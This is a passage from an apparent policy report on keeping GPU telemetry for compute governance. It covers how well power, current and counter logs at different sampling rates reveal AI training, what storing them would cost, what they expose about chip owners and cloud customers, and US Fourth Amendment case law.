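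They then discarded samples to imitate a slower recorder. Accuracy was 96.6% at the full rate and 94.6% at 38,000 samples a second, 1/256 of that rate. The worst result, 92.1%, came at 76,000 samples a second, so some of the variation is probably chance. Almost all the signal was below 20,000 cycles a second, and a recorder needs at least two samples per cycle, which explains why 38,000 were nearly enough. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that in separate recordings on an H200, 99.3% of the variation in training traces was also below 20,000 cycles a second. Waveforms are by far the largest logs, and this evidence gives little reason to store them at 10 million samples a second.

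The phases of training differed most clearly at frequencies below 200 cycles a second, so a few hundred samples a second might also be enough to tell them apart. This is a guess, because the slowest rate Gargiulo and Kulp tested was 38,000 samples a second, and the counters in the other study were sampled once a second. Rahman and Tajdari list other sampling rates as future work.

The probe used in both studies of electrical current detects only changes faster than about 34 cycles a second, not steady current, so a record keeper can't add up its traces into an energy total before deleting them. The total kept for years has to come from a separate meter.

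### From a labelled window to a finding about a run

At a false-flag rate of 3.1%, a chip that did no training would collect about 88 false flags a day, because a day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds. One flagged window is therefore weak evidence of training, and an investigator should count flags over a longer period. At the measured rates, an hour of training would produce about 119 flags in 120 windows, compared with about four for an hour of other work.

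Those two counts are far apart, but the calculation assumes that errors are random, and a classifier probably misreads the same programs every time they run. Kimpson tested two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, fitted to different sets of recordings, on new traces. One labelled every prefill window as training, and the other labelled 2.4% of them that way. With the first version, counting flags for a week would only make the investigator more confident in a wrong conclusion.

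Kimpson's own method learns what a chip's declared work looks like instead of what training looks like. The operator declares what the chip will do, and the investigator records samples of that work. A model called an isolation forest learns from these samples and gives a high score to any window that is easy to separate from them. The monitor checks a new window every second and raises an alarm when three of the last five are unusual.

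On the test day, Kimpson placed 192 episodes of undeclared training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, inside declared inference. The recording cut four of them short. Kimpson counted the monitor as detecting all of the other 188, including 47 that began while an alarm was already on. The median delay was three seconds for the episodes that set off a new alarm.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 29 minutes of that time. It raised no false alarms in those 29 minutes, which is compatible with a true rate of up to six an hour on a busy chip. An alarm also doesn't identify training, because the monitor was in alarm almost continuously during undeclared non-AI work too. The investigator learns that the chip was doing undeclared work and still has to find out what it was.

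If such a monitor proved reliable, the keeper could store detailed records for less time. It would keep those from the minutes around each alarm for an inquiry and delete the rest within days. But a monitor may also raise no alarm because it is broken, and nobody can check for this after the detailed records are deleted.

All three studies are small compared with the runs that laws address. Rahman and Tajdari trained models of up to 70 billion parameters on at most eight chips. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip, and Kimpson used one chip and a single model of 168 million parameters. The example run uses 25,000 chips. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to stay distinctive because their chips have to communicate so much, but this plausible prediction is untested. In both classifier studies, some attempts at disguise also made detection less successful.

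A correct label can still be misleading in reinforcement learning. A classifier would correctly label the chips that generate a model's attempts at tasks as running inference, even though their work is part of a training project.

### What averages preserve

Supercomputer centers have long sorted jobs using coarser records than these, to save energy or find faulty jobs. The studies of this sorting assume a cooperative operator, as Kimpson points out about several of them, so an investigator should treat their results as a best case.

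The most useful comparison is with Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads*, Karimi, Sattar and colleagues (2024) took power readings recorded every second from each server throughout 2021. They averaged these over ten-second intervals, then across all the servers working on the same job. For each job, they calculated 186 features, most of them counts of how often power rose or fell by a certain amount in each quarter of the job. They compressed these features to ten numbers and grouped jobs with similar numbers.

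About 60,000 of roughly 200,000 jobs ended up in 119 usable classes. The rest did not form groups that were large or uniform enough. The ten-second averages evidently kept the broad shape of many jobs, such as long plateaus and large swings. But the jobs weren't labeled as training or inference, so the study can't show whether the averages also kept the differences between the two. Most machine-learning jobs were in the same high-power, compute-intensive group as most aerodynamics jobs, which suggests that an investigator would learn little from the broad groups alone.

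The scheme also relied on the scheduler's logs to determine which servers ran each job and when. Keeping ten-second averages but deleting the job records would make these profiles impossible to build.

German supercomputing centers often work with even less data. *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024) describes classifying a job by its "footprint", the average or maximum of a few measurements over its whole duration. It also reports attempts to sort these footprints with simple thresholds. These methods classify jobs from summary records, but the categories are ones like "faulty" or "worth optimizing". Other researchers have pooled readings across machines instead of over time. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) reports identifying programs with one power sensor for a whole rack of servers.

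An average removes the part of the signal that repeats with each training step. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied this with a simulated data center, in which power rises while the chips compute and falls while they exchange results, roughly once a second. If a meter averages over τ seconds, a swing that repeats f times a second shrinks to this share of its true size:

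|sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

For a training step that repeats 0.9 times a second, the formula gives:

| Averaging period | Share of the swing that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 70% |
| 1 second | 11% |
| 10 seconds | At most 3.5% |
| 1 minute | At most 0.6% |
| 1 hour | At most 0.01% |

The simulated detector failed at about the point expected from the table. At a 1% false alarm rate, it found 94% of training runs when the meter averaged over half a second and 32% when it averaged over a full second. Taking readings less often had a similar effect. The detector found nearly every run with two readings a second and 33% with one a second, but did no better than chance with one every two seconds. These are predictions from a model, and the authors built the inference half of it themselves and have not checked that half against measured traces.

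One reading a second was enough for Rahman and Tajdari because their classifier had nine signals from each chip, including memory use and traffic. The simulated investigator had only one power figure for the whole building and was looking for the regular timing of the steps. The same sampling rate can therefore be enough for chip-level logs but not for a building's power meter. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence collects several of the same chip-level signals, so its logs might support classification if it samples them often enough.

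None of these studies tests hourly or daily averages of AI work. For a single chip, average speed would probably fail for the same reason a total does. Average power might help, since Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements from Microsoft's data centers in which inference drew less power than training. But they removed absolute levels of power and memory use from the step that separates training from inference, because those levels depend too much on the model and the chip. Hourly readings are more useful across thousands of chips, where shared pauses can reveal a large synchronized job. If such a job runs for weeks, it is very likely to be training, although a large scientific simulation could also keep many chips in step.

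A roll-up can store statistics other than averages. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) reduced a minute of chip readings from 3,780 values, 540 from each of seven sensors, to 28 numbers. These were the variance of each sensor's readings, which measures how much they fluctuate, and the covariance of each pair of sensors, which measures how far their readings fluctuate together. Using a minute from the middle of a job, a random forest was 93% accurate at identifying which of 26 neural network designs the chip was training. It did better with these summaries than with a more conventional compression that kept at least as many numbers.

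The result was worse for the first minute of a job, at 82%, probably because loading and preparing data looks much the same for every network. So if a keeper saves only part of each job, the middle is a better choice than the start.

Variances by the minute can be combined into an exact variance for the hour if the keeper stores each minute's number of readings, their sums and the sums of their products. Histograms can also be added together, and *Minos* (2026), which classifies scientific and AI programs by their power use and performance, represents a program's power spikes as a histogram. Either would be a better candidate than a plain average for a record between the two tiers. But every labelled job in the MIT data was a training job, and the summaries covered one minute. Someone would have to test whether hourly variances can separate training from inference before basing a schedule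 on them.

### Keeping an old trace readable

To identify the work behind a stored trace, an investigator needs to compare it with recordings of known work. The comparison may fail if those recordings come from different hardware. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier stayed above 90% accuracy when they trained it on one type of data-center chip and tested it on another, but often fell below 50% when they trained it on a consumer graphics chip and tested it on data-center chips.

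Training on a broad collection of recordings largely solved this problem for on-chip counters. A classifier trained on eight types of chip was more than 99% accurate on the ninth, whichever type was left out. The other chips had run similar workloads, however, so this is stronger evidence that the classifier can handle unfamiliar hardware than that it can handle unfamiliar work. For counter logs, a shared library of recordings from many chips might be enough, without separate recordings from every site.

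Current traces seem to depend more on recording conditions. The two published classifiers that disagreed about prefill were trained on traces from an H200, and Kimpson applied them to traces from the same chip model, but the workloads, sampling rate and filtering differed.

Signatures can also change from day to day. Kimpson recorded decode in five runs over five days. A reference built from several days' recordings flagged only five of 850 windows, all at the very start of a run. A reference built from about four minutes of a single run flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, but only 11% of the rest of its own run. Even an idle chip varied, with 9% of windows flagged on one day and 0.1% the day before.

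Five days is much shorter than any likely retention period, and none of the three studies tested whether a signature lasts for months. In that time, an owner may update drivers, change the cooling or rewrite the software. Experience on Summit suggests that the mix of work changes too. Karimi and colleagues designed their system to look for new classes every three or four months, with a person deciding whether to add them. A follow-up, *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads*, is about tracking such changes.

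The reference also has to be complete. In one of Kimpson's tests, the model was trained only on decode, but the recordings used to set the alarm threshold also included an idle chip. Idling looked so unlike decode that the threshold rose above the scores for training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of training and raised no alarm on declared work, so nothing appeared to be wrong. A test on known training exposed the fault. The monitor flagged 0.17% of those windows, while a working monitor flagged all of them.

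For current traces, then, the keeper should store a reference set next to the fine tier:

- recordings of every kind of declared work, made on the same chips over several days and while an inspector can confirm what is running
- some recordings of known training, to test that the detector still works
- the sensor settings, software versions, detector and threshold in use at the time.

This reference set has to last as long as the newest trace that depends on it. If a hold keeps a trace longer, it should also cover the references. The owner may have sold or scrapped the chips by the time an inquiry starts, and then nobody can record the references again.

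### The coarsest record for each question

The table combines these results with the calculations for totals and dates. "Measured" means someone tested the record on real hardware, "simulated" means they tested it on modelled data, and "inferred" means the entry follows from arithmetic or from evidence about something else. A coarser record might also work for the measured entries, but these studies don't establish that.

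| Question | Coarsest record likely to be enough | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Could this site have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year? | One total for the year | Inferred, and useful only if the total is too low |
| How much compute did a run of several months use? | Daily totals for the chips involved | Inferred, with a boundary error of under 2% for the example run |
| Which chips worked together on a large run? | Hourly totals for every chip | Inferred from the interruptions to Llama 3 |
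| What broad pattern of power use did a job have? | Ten-second averages for the whole job, with scheduler records | Measured on Summit, without labels for training |
| Which of 26 known networks was a chip training? | 28 variances and covariances for one minute | Measured, 93% in the middle of a job |
| Was this chip training a model? | Five seconds of nine on-chip signals, read once a second | Measured, 98% |
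| Was it training, judging by supply current alone? | Five seconds at 38,000 samples a second | Measured on one chip, 95% |
| Was a whole data center running one large training job? | Five minutes of power readings, two a second, each averaged over no more than half a second | Simulated |
| Did a chip depart from its declared work, and when? | Continuous current at 200,000 samples a second, with reference recordings | Measured on one chip, all 188 episodes |
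| Was a chip training, judging by hourly or daily averages alone? | Probably no record this coarse is enough | Inferred, with no test in these studies |

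## Estimating the storage each level of detail needs

For the reference cluster, the records that answer these questions range from a few gigabytes a year to several petabytes a day (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). The volume of any log is the product of five numbers:

chips × metrics × readings per day × bytes per reading × days kept

Suppose the keeper records 50 metrics from every chip every second. NVIDIA collects a similar number, 52, from chips and their links.

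100,000 × 50 × 86,400 = 4.32 × 10^11 readings a day

An uncompressed reading takes 16 bytes, eight for the time and eight for the value, so the log grows by 6.9 terabytes (TB) a day, or 2.5 petabytes (PB) a year.

A signed daily total takes much less space, at 100 bytes, with 16 for the total, eight for the time, 12 for the chip's identifier and 64 for a typical signature. One such record per chip per day comes to 3.65 gigabytes (GB) a year for the whole cluster. The total gets 16 bytes because an eight-byte counter can't go higher than about 1.8 × 10^19, and a reference chip does that many operations in less than 13 hours. Eight bytes would be enough if the counter used larger units, such as billions of operations.

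Whoever keeps the log can largely choose how often to take readings, and AI clusters vary widely. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 chips that collects its metrics every 30 seconds. McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam (2025), in *Agora*, a system for billing cloud customers by what they use, read the counters about ten times a second. At that rate, the reference log would grow by 69 TB a day before compression. They point out that NVIDIA's software reports each activity counter as an average over the interval since the last reading. Taking readings less often therefore loses detail about timing but leaves the total just as accurate.

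### How many bytes a reading takes

In 2015, Facebook's monitoring systems produced about 12 million readings a second, compared with the five million the reference cluster would produce. *Gorilla* (Pelkonen, Franklin and colleagues) describes the database Facebook built, which shrinks a reading from 16 bytes to an average of 1.37 without losing any information.

The software compresses times and values separately. Most readings arrive at a fixed interval, so it stores only the difference between the latest interval and the one before, which takes a single bit if they are equal. For each value, it compares the binary digits with those of the previous reading and stores the part that changed. At 1.37 bytes per reading, the reference log shrinks to 0.59 TB a day, or 216 TB a year.

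Chip counters may not compress so well. Temperature barely changes from one second to the next, but tensor-core activity can jump with every reading. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, provide a check from a working AI cluster. They recorded 756 NVIDIA chips every second for 31 days and collected 162 GB. If every chip reported throughout, that is 80 bytes per chip per second, or a little under five bytes for each of the 17 numerical signals they list, including its share of job names and other labels.

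*Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026) reports that the Summit supercomputer's 460,000 readings a second compress to 1 megabyte (MB) a second, and that a year of them takes 8.5 TB. These figures conflict, because 1 MB a second adds up to 31.5 TB a year. The first implies 2.2 bytes per reading and the second 0.6, with Facebook's average in between. SuperMUC-NG, a supercomputer near Munich, stores 60,000 readings a second and keeps them for 30 days in 2.5 TB, according to *Operational Data Analytics in Practice* (2021). That is 16 bytes per reading, the same as with no compression.

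Labels can take up more space than the readings themselves. *STREAM*, by Adamson, Osborne and colleagues, reports that in May 2023 hardware readings from the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee arrived as 59,300 messages a second, averaging about 105 bytes each. Saving every reading as a separate message that repeats the machine's name and the metric's name would take many times the space of a compressed log.

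| System | Bytes per reading | Reference cluster's log at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Summit | 0.6 to 2.2 | 0.25 to 0.94 TB a day |
| Facebook's Gorilla | 1.37 | 0.59 TB a day |
| Academic AI cluster (Lei and colleagues) | 4.7 | 2.0 TB a day |
| SuperMUC-NG | 16 | 6.9 TB a day |
| Frontier's messages, if each carries one reading | 105 | 45 TB a day |

The AI cluster's figure is the best for planning because it comes from recent chips doing AI work. A budget of 2 TB a day is therefore more realistic than Gorilla's 0.59 TB. A cautious upper figure is 6.9 TB a day, as long as the software stores each label only once.

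Oak Ridge's own data volumes are of the same order of magnitude. In *Navigating Exascale Operational Data Analytics*, Shin, Osborne and colleagues report that the laboratory collects 4.2 to 4.5 TB a day. Power and temperature readings from the computing hardware make up about 537 GB of that, which closely matches the message rate above. The file system produces six times as much, 3.3 TB a day. Anyone who keeps storage and network logs alongside the chip counters should expect those logs to take up most of the space.

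### Waveforms, traces and memory copies

Waveforms take far more space than counters. Kimpson used a 16-bit recorder taking 199,808 samples a second, which produces 34.5 GB per chip per day. His 23.4 hours of recordings come to about 34 GB, but recording every chip in the reference cluster would produce 3.5 PB a day. The volume would fall to about 660 TB a day at 38,000 samples a second, a rate that still gave Gargiulo and Kulp 95% accuracy.

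Waveforms take up so much storage because they are recorded continuously. If the keeper saved one five-second window from each hour, the volume would fall by a factor of 720, to 4.8 TB a day at the full rate and 0.9 TB a day at the lower rate. Those windows would be enough for a classifier but not for Kimpson's monitor, which would have to run on the live signal.

Full copies of memory need the next most storage. One copy of 80 GB from each of 100,000 chips is 8 PB. If the keeper copies each chip every ten days, the average is 800 TB a day. This would rise in proportion to the memory on each chip. Supercomputer designers already treat copies on this scale as a strain. *Transitioning from file-based HPC workflows to streaming data pipelines* (2021) estimates that copying all of Summit's chip memory 50 times would take about 21 PB, or 8% of its 250 PB file system. Fifty copies of the reference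 cluster's memory would take 400 PB, well over half of Frontier's 650 PB file system. Storing a short cryptographic fingerprint of each copy instead would remove nearly all of this volume.

Event traces are a level of detail between counters and waveforms. They list individual operations instead of taking readings at fixed times. ByteDance traces how chips exchange data during training so that its engineers can find faults. *Mycroft* (2025) reports that a job on 10,000 chips generates about 3 TB of these traces a day and that ByteDance discards them after one day. At the same rate per chip, the reference cluster would generate 30 TB a day. *ARGUS* (2026), a tracing system for clusters of more than 10,000 chips, records the start and duration of every kernel, a small program that runs on the chip. It summarizes the kernels in each time window in a few kilobytes for quick searches and sends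 the complete traces to cheaper bulk storage.

### What the volumes cost

The cost estimates assume round, illustrative prices of $300 a year to keep one terabyte in cloud storage and $30,000 for a chip. At that price, the reference cluster's chips cost $3 billion, or $600 million a year if they last five years. Buildings, networks and electricity would add to the cluster's cost and make storage a smaller share of it.

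The last column of the table shows how long an owner could keep each record by spending 1% of the chips' yearly cost, or $6 million a year, on that record alone. At the assumed price, this pays for 20 PB of storage.

| Record for the whole cluster | Volume per day | Yearly cost of keeping the latest 12 months | Retention period that 1% would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signed total per chip per day | 10 MB | About $1 | No practical limit |
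| One metric per chip, hourly, 16 bytes | 38 MB | About $4 | No practical limit |
| 50 metrics every second, 1.37 bytes | 0.59 TB | $65,000 | 93 years |
| 50 metrics every second, 4.7 bytes | 2.0 TB | $220,000 | 27 years |
| 50 metrics every second, 16 bytes | 6.9 TB | $760,000 | 8 years |
| Communication traces at ByteDance's rate | 30 TB | $3.3 million | 22 months |
| A copy of each chip's memory every ten days | 800 TB | $88 million | 25 days |
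| Continuous current at 200,000 samples a second | 3.5 PB | $380 million | 6 days |

Keeping a year of continuous waveforms would cost nearly two-thirds as much as the chips. Keeping a year of uncompressed counters would cost about an eighth of one percent of the chips' cost, or less than $8 per chip. If storage were ten times as expensive as assumed, the counters would still cost only a little over 1%. Data volume grows in proportion to the number of chips, so a small operator pays about the same per chip as a large one, apart from the fixed cost of running a storage system.

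### Copying, exporting and searching

A log kept in only one place can be lost in a fire or a dispute. Facebook wrote every reading to machines in two regions, which doubles the volume, and an investigator who doesn't trust the owner will want another copy. Network traffic grows faster than stored volume because it includes both sending each copy and reading the data. At Oak Ridge, Adamson and colleagues found that 72 MB a second of new telemetry became 300 MB a second of network traffic once they counted replication and reading.

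The reference cluster's uncompressed counters would arrive at 80 MB a second, only slightly faster. Oak Ridge ran its collection system on six servers, and four of them could sustain the load. Continuous waveforms would arrive at 40 GB a second, more than five times the combined theoretical limit of the six servers' network connections, even before any data is copied.

Collecting logs from so many machines may be harder than handling the volume of data. McDougall and colleagues tested their billing system with 400 to 800 chips and found that the number of machines reporting to one server, not how often each took a reading, limited the system. In their design, each host compresses and encrypts its log before sending it. A cluster of 100,000 chips would probably need several layers of collection servers.

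Exporting 90 days of counters at 2 TB a day, about 180 TB in total, takes less than two days over a dedicated link of 10 gigabits a second. One day of continuous waveforms would take 32 days over the same link, so an investigator would have to analyze them at the site. A slow interface can delay even the export of counters. According to the release notes for NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*, customers can get all their data through its programming interface, but NVIDIA has added basic rate limits. A limit that suits a dashboard might make a bulk export take weeks, so a retention schedule should specify how quickly the keeper has to deliver the records.

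A price per terabyte doesn't include the time and memory needed to search the records. In 2013, Facebook's engineers waited tens of seconds for a query covering a few thousand time series, so some ran fewer queries. Pelkonen and colleagues solved this by keeping the latest 26 hours of data in working memory, since at least 85% of queries concerned that period. This would help investigators little, because they usually search older records.

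Before anyone analyzes the data, Oak Ridge's software averages raw readings over intervals such as 15 seconds, lines them up by machine and adds the job records. Shin and colleagues found that raw data is seldom usable for analysis without this step, which takes a lot of computing and data movement. They eventually had the system process readings as they arrived, to avoid a large backlog later.

An investigator could avoid most of the searching by starting with coarse records. A year of hourly readings of one metric is about 14 GB and fits in an ordinary server's memory. Once the investigator has used these readings to identify a group of chips and a range of dates, they need per-second records only for those chips and dates. For the example run, with 25,000 chips over 116 days, those records would take about 60 TB at the AI cluster's density, or 200 TB without compression. Either amount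 would fit on one of Oak Ridge's six servers, which have 288 TB of drives each. An order to keep the complete counter history of a suspicious run would therefore cost the owner very little.

### Storage on the chip

Memory inside a chip is much scarcer than disk space, and a log kept there has to survive until someone collects it. If inspectors visit every quarter, the chip needs room for about 90 days. Readings at fixed intervals don't need a time each, because their order gives the time, so eight bytes are enough. One reading a minute then takes:

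90 × 1,440 × 8 bytes = about 1 MB

Eight bytes can also hold the number of operations a chip performs in a minute, though not in its lifetime. Recording 50 metrics every minute would take 52 MB, and recording 50 every second would take about 3.1 GB. Nobody has built the secure meter that would store this log, so its capacity is undecided, but 1 MB is a modest requirement for a chip with 80 GB of working memory. Three gigabytes of protected storage that keeps its contents without power would be a much larger requirement, so per-second records will almost certainly have to be stored on a disk outside the chip.

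The host machine's disk has ample room for the logs. Lei and colleagues measured 20 to 100 MB of compressed logs per server per day, on servers with more than 5 TB of local storage. Even at the higher rate, a server would take over 130 years to fill that space. But the chip owner controls the disk and could alter or delete the logs, so logs kept there need signatures or frequent copies elsewhere.

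Flash wear limits how often the chip can save this log. A 1 MB log that replaces its oldest readings first would be completely overwritten about four times a year, which is harmless. Saving every reading separately is a problem because a 4,096-byte flash block holds 512 of these readings. If the chip rewrote the whole block each time it added one, it would rewrite every block about 2,000 times a year. Saving once an hour would reduce that to about 35. The chip would then have at most 480 bytes of unsaved readings for each metric, which a capacitor like O'Gara and colleagues' could save in a power cut.

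If an inspector arrives late, the log will have overwritten its earliest minutes, but the 16-byte lifetime total will still include the compute from that period.

### Does volume justify deleting per-second counters?

Based on the arithmetic, a chip owner could reasonably keep per-second counters for years, though some might object that there are too many of them. Several organizations already keep comparable amounts of data. *Building a fault-tolerant metrics storage system at Airbnb* (Kumar) describes a system that takes in 50 million readings a second, ten times the reference cluster's rate. ClickHouse (2025), a database supplier writing about its own customer, claims that OpenAI takes in petabytes of logs every day. If so, the uncompressed counters would add less than 1% to that volume.

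Oak Ridge has gone furthest in planning for long retention. Adamson and colleagues aim to keep as much telemetry as possible for the lifetime of the laboratory's systems, and they consider the data rate for 20 PB over five years "relatively meager". The reference cluster's counters would produce 12.6 PB, uncompressed, over the same period. Shin and colleagues describe a storage plan with four tiers. It keeps raw data, about 1 TB a day, for three days in the streaming system, a week in a fast database, five years in bulk storage and indefinitely on tape. Oak Ridge can therefore save money by moving raw readings off the expensive tiers quickly, without destroying them. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025) reports that Argonne National Laboratory also sends five-second readings from the chips of its Polaris supercomputer to permanent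 storage.

Other operators delete detailed records, partly to save space. SuperMUC-NG's operators delete its detailed readings after 30 days but keep per-job summaries, which grow by about 10 GB a month, a rate they consider sustainable for years. This is a working two-tier system, though it is meant to improve performance rather than support investigations. Facebook averaged its older data over longer intervals because it valued cheaper storage and faster queries over long periods more than precision. Both choices make sense for engineers, who mostly want to know what is wrong now. But an investigator may want to know what happened two years ago, and in that case saving a few hundred thousand dollars a year would not justify deleting the counters.

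Continuous waveforms and routine copies of memory are too expensive to store for long. An owner could keep them for days or weeks, or keep selected pieces for longer. Event traces are a borderline case, affordable to store for a year or two but expensive to search. Cost doesn't meaningfully limit how long an owner can keep totals, hourly readings or per-second counters, and even five-second samples of the waveform are cheap enough to keep for years. The reason for deleting per-second counters after a few weeks therefore has to be what they would expose about the chip owner, rather than storage cost.

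## Judging what detailed logs reveal about chip owners and their customers

Anyone who obtains a chip owner's logs, such as a thief, a rival or an official whose interest goes beyond the inquiry, can use them for purposes other than checking compliance. What they could learn depends largely on the bin width.

### From yearly totals to waveforms

A yearly total shows the scale of an owner's activity. The reference cluster's meter would record 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP in a year if every chip worked throughout, so a total of 10^27 would mean that about a fifth of the capacity went unused. Rivals can often estimate a cluster's size from its power supply or from reported chip purchases, so the idle share may be all they learn from the total. Knowing that share would still help a large customer negotiate a discount.

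Daily totals show when large runs start and end. If the example run began on 1 March, the totals for its 25,000 chips would show steady work until 25 June. Developers usually test and adjust a model before releasing it, so a rival who saw the June date could guess when to expect an announcement and plan its own around it. A run that stopped after three weeks might look like a failure, which would also interest investors. Daily totals for the whole cluster reveal less, because they would rise by a third if the run began on idle chips but would hardly change if it replaced other work.

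Hourly readings also show how demand rises and falls over the day. Chips that answer questions from the public are busiest when the users are awake, so the timing of the peaks suggests where those users live. A rival can also learn how often the hardware fails from the same shared pauses that help an investigator group chips.

Per-second counters expose a developer's efficiency. The example run would need 14 million fewer chip-hours at 50% of peak speed than at 40%. That would save about $28 million at $2 per chip-hour, the price Baker and colleagues assume for an H100. A rival who saw the better figure would learn that it was possible, but not how the developer had achieved it. Separate counters for each number format, which NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence collects, would show whether the developer had switched to faster 8-bit arithmetic.

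These counters can even narrow down the size of an unreleased model, if each training step lasts several seconds. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a piece of text), provided the chips repeat no work. Suppose the readings for the example run dip every six seconds:

10^19 FLOP per second × 6 seconds = 6 × 10^19 FLOP per step

6 × 10^19 ÷ 6 = 10^19 = weights × tokens per step

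A rival who guessed that each step used 20 million tokens would estimate that the model has 500 billion weights. This estimate is rough, because the token guess could easily be wrong by a factor of two and many models use only some of their weights for each token, but it would still be useful to the rival. When chips serve a finished model, their per-second activity follows incoming requests, so a rival could estimate demand and, from published prices, revenue.

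Waveforms can contain clues to a model's structure. Researchers have recovered details such as the number of layers in a neural network from the power draw or electromagnetic emissions of the processor running it, mostly on small, simple processors. Doing the same with one chip among thousands that run a model together would be much harder. But O'Gara and colleagues point out that techniques for extracting information from hardware keep improving, partly because attackers now use machine learning. Stored waveforms that look harmless now may therefore reveal more in five years.

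### Developers, cloud providers and customers

Logs from chips that a developer owns mainly expose the developer's own plans and methods. If the developer rents the chips, the logs also expose the cloud provider's business and the activities of its other customers. The entries in this table follow from how the chips work and from the earlier calculations, and nobody has tested them as attacks.

| Record | Developer | Cloud provider | Cloud's other customers |
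|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly totals | Scale of its computing | Share of capacity in use | Little, unless one of them rents much of the cluster |
| Daily totals per chip | Start, end or abandonment of large runs | How fast it fills new capacity | Growth, and differences between weekdays and weekends |
| Hourly totals per chip | Which chips worked together | Failure rates, and spare capacity at night | When their own users are active |
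| Per-second counters | Efficiency, number formats, length of a training step | Quality of its hardware and network | Demand from moment to moment, and type of work |
| Waveforms | Hints about model structure | Little more than the counters show | Hints about the models they run |

The provider can also read the logs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all rent out chips and develop AI models, so a competitor may hold a developer's usage history. Lu (2025) explains in *Compute Monitoring*, a study of American constitutional law, that all three let customers encrypt their data with keys the provider doesn't hold. They also offer confidential computing, which isolates data even while a chip is processing it. These tools protect prompts, training data and weights, but the provider still has to know how long the chips were in use to bill for them.

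Cloud customers have the least say over what usage logs disclose. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that meters disclose information only with the knowledge and consent of the hardware's owner or operator. This would not require the knowledge or consent of a hospital or defense ministry that rents the chips, even though a sudden burst of work on the ministry's chips could reveal an operation. Baker and colleagues note that some AI companies offer a "zero data retention" option, under which they don't store the customer's prompts. A usage log could still record when those prompts arrived.

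### What household electricity meters show about bin width

Household electricity meters pose the same trade-off, and researchers have studied them for much longer. A traditional meter gives the utility one figure a month, while a smart meter may take thousands of readings. A refrigerator draws power in a different pattern from a television, so someone who knows the patterns can work out from a smart meter's readings which appliances a household has and when it uses them.

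The interval between readings needed to detect an appliance depends on how long it runs. Researchers who look for the jumps in load when appliances switch on and off have found that detection gets worse once the interval exceeds half the time the appliance is on. This is probably because a run always fills at least one whole interval if the intervals are no more than half as long as the run. With longer intervals, the run may only partly fill two of them, and neither reading then shows the appliance's full load. By this rule, detecting a kettle that boils for four minutes takes a reading every two minutes, and detecting a dryer that runs for an hour takes one every half hour.

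Wider time bins don't hide everything. In *The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles*, Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues (2026) tried to predict eight facts about Austrian households from a single week of readings. They had a year of 15-minute data from 1,589 suburban homes, 1,208 of which had complete enough records. They added the readings up into progressively wider bins, as far as one total for the week, and trained classifiers on each version. They then tested each classifier on arbitrary weeks from households left out of its training.

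Accuracy fell as the bins widened, except between 15 minutes and an hour and between one day and seven, where it was stable. The classifiers could infer the size of the dwelling even from coarse data, presumably because large homes use more electricity at any time scale. They could detect the use of a swimming pool only from finer readings.

The plateaus suggest that widening a log's bins protects the owner only when it averages away a pattern that a reader could use. In these homes, most of the loss came somewhere between an hour and a day, where household routines disappear. A chip log has several such boundaries. The regular dips of a training step disappear in bins of seconds, the daily cycle of customer demand in daily totals, and the dates of a months-long run only in something close to a yearly total. Going from one-minute to ten-minute readings would therefore save storage but probably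 give the developer little extra privacy.

Pooling also protects customers less than it seems to. Researchers have found that an attacker who sees only the combined 15-minute readings of 20 households can identify a household much more often than by guessing. A cloud provider that publishes totals for a whole cluster may expose its largest customer in the same way, particularly if that customer rents a quarter of the chips.

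The comparison with household meters fails in several ways. A household meter records the combined use of all appliances, whereas chip logs record each chip separately. Household activities last minutes or hours, so daily totals hide most of them, but a 116-day training run is still obvious in daily totals. Radovanovic and colleagues also assume that the attacker can learn from many households with known characteristics. Only a handful of companies train the largest models, so a rival would have few labeled examples besides its own runs, though those might be very good ones.

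### Searches and compelled reports in American law

Bin width has already mattered in a court case, *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (Seventh Circuit, 2018). Residents of Naperville, Illinois, challenged the city's public utility, which recorded their electricity use every 15 minutes, kept the readings for up to three years and did not let them opt out. The court held that collecting the readings was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches by the government, because they revealed details of life inside the home. But it found the search reasonable, partly because the utility staff who reviewed the data had no interest in prosecuting anyone and the police needed a warrant or court order to get it.

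The judges warned that shorter intervals or easier police access could change their conclusion. They ruled at an early stage of the case, when they had to accept the residents' plausible allegations about what the readings revealed, so they did not find that 15 minutes is a technical threshold. They considered the collection of the readings and did not separately analyze the three-year retention period.

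American courts are unlikely to apply the Naperville reasoning directly to AI logs, because the Fourth Amendment gives the home its strongest protection and a data center is a workplace. A chip owner could still argue that its own case is stronger, because an investigator collects AI logs to enforce a rule.

Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, such as the phone numbers they dial. Lu concludes that this doctrine probably covers the amount of compute a customer bought and the provider's usage logs, since providers use them for routine business, but that training data and models the customer has encrypted would probably remain protected. Courts have not settled how much privacy customers can expect for data stored in the cloud.

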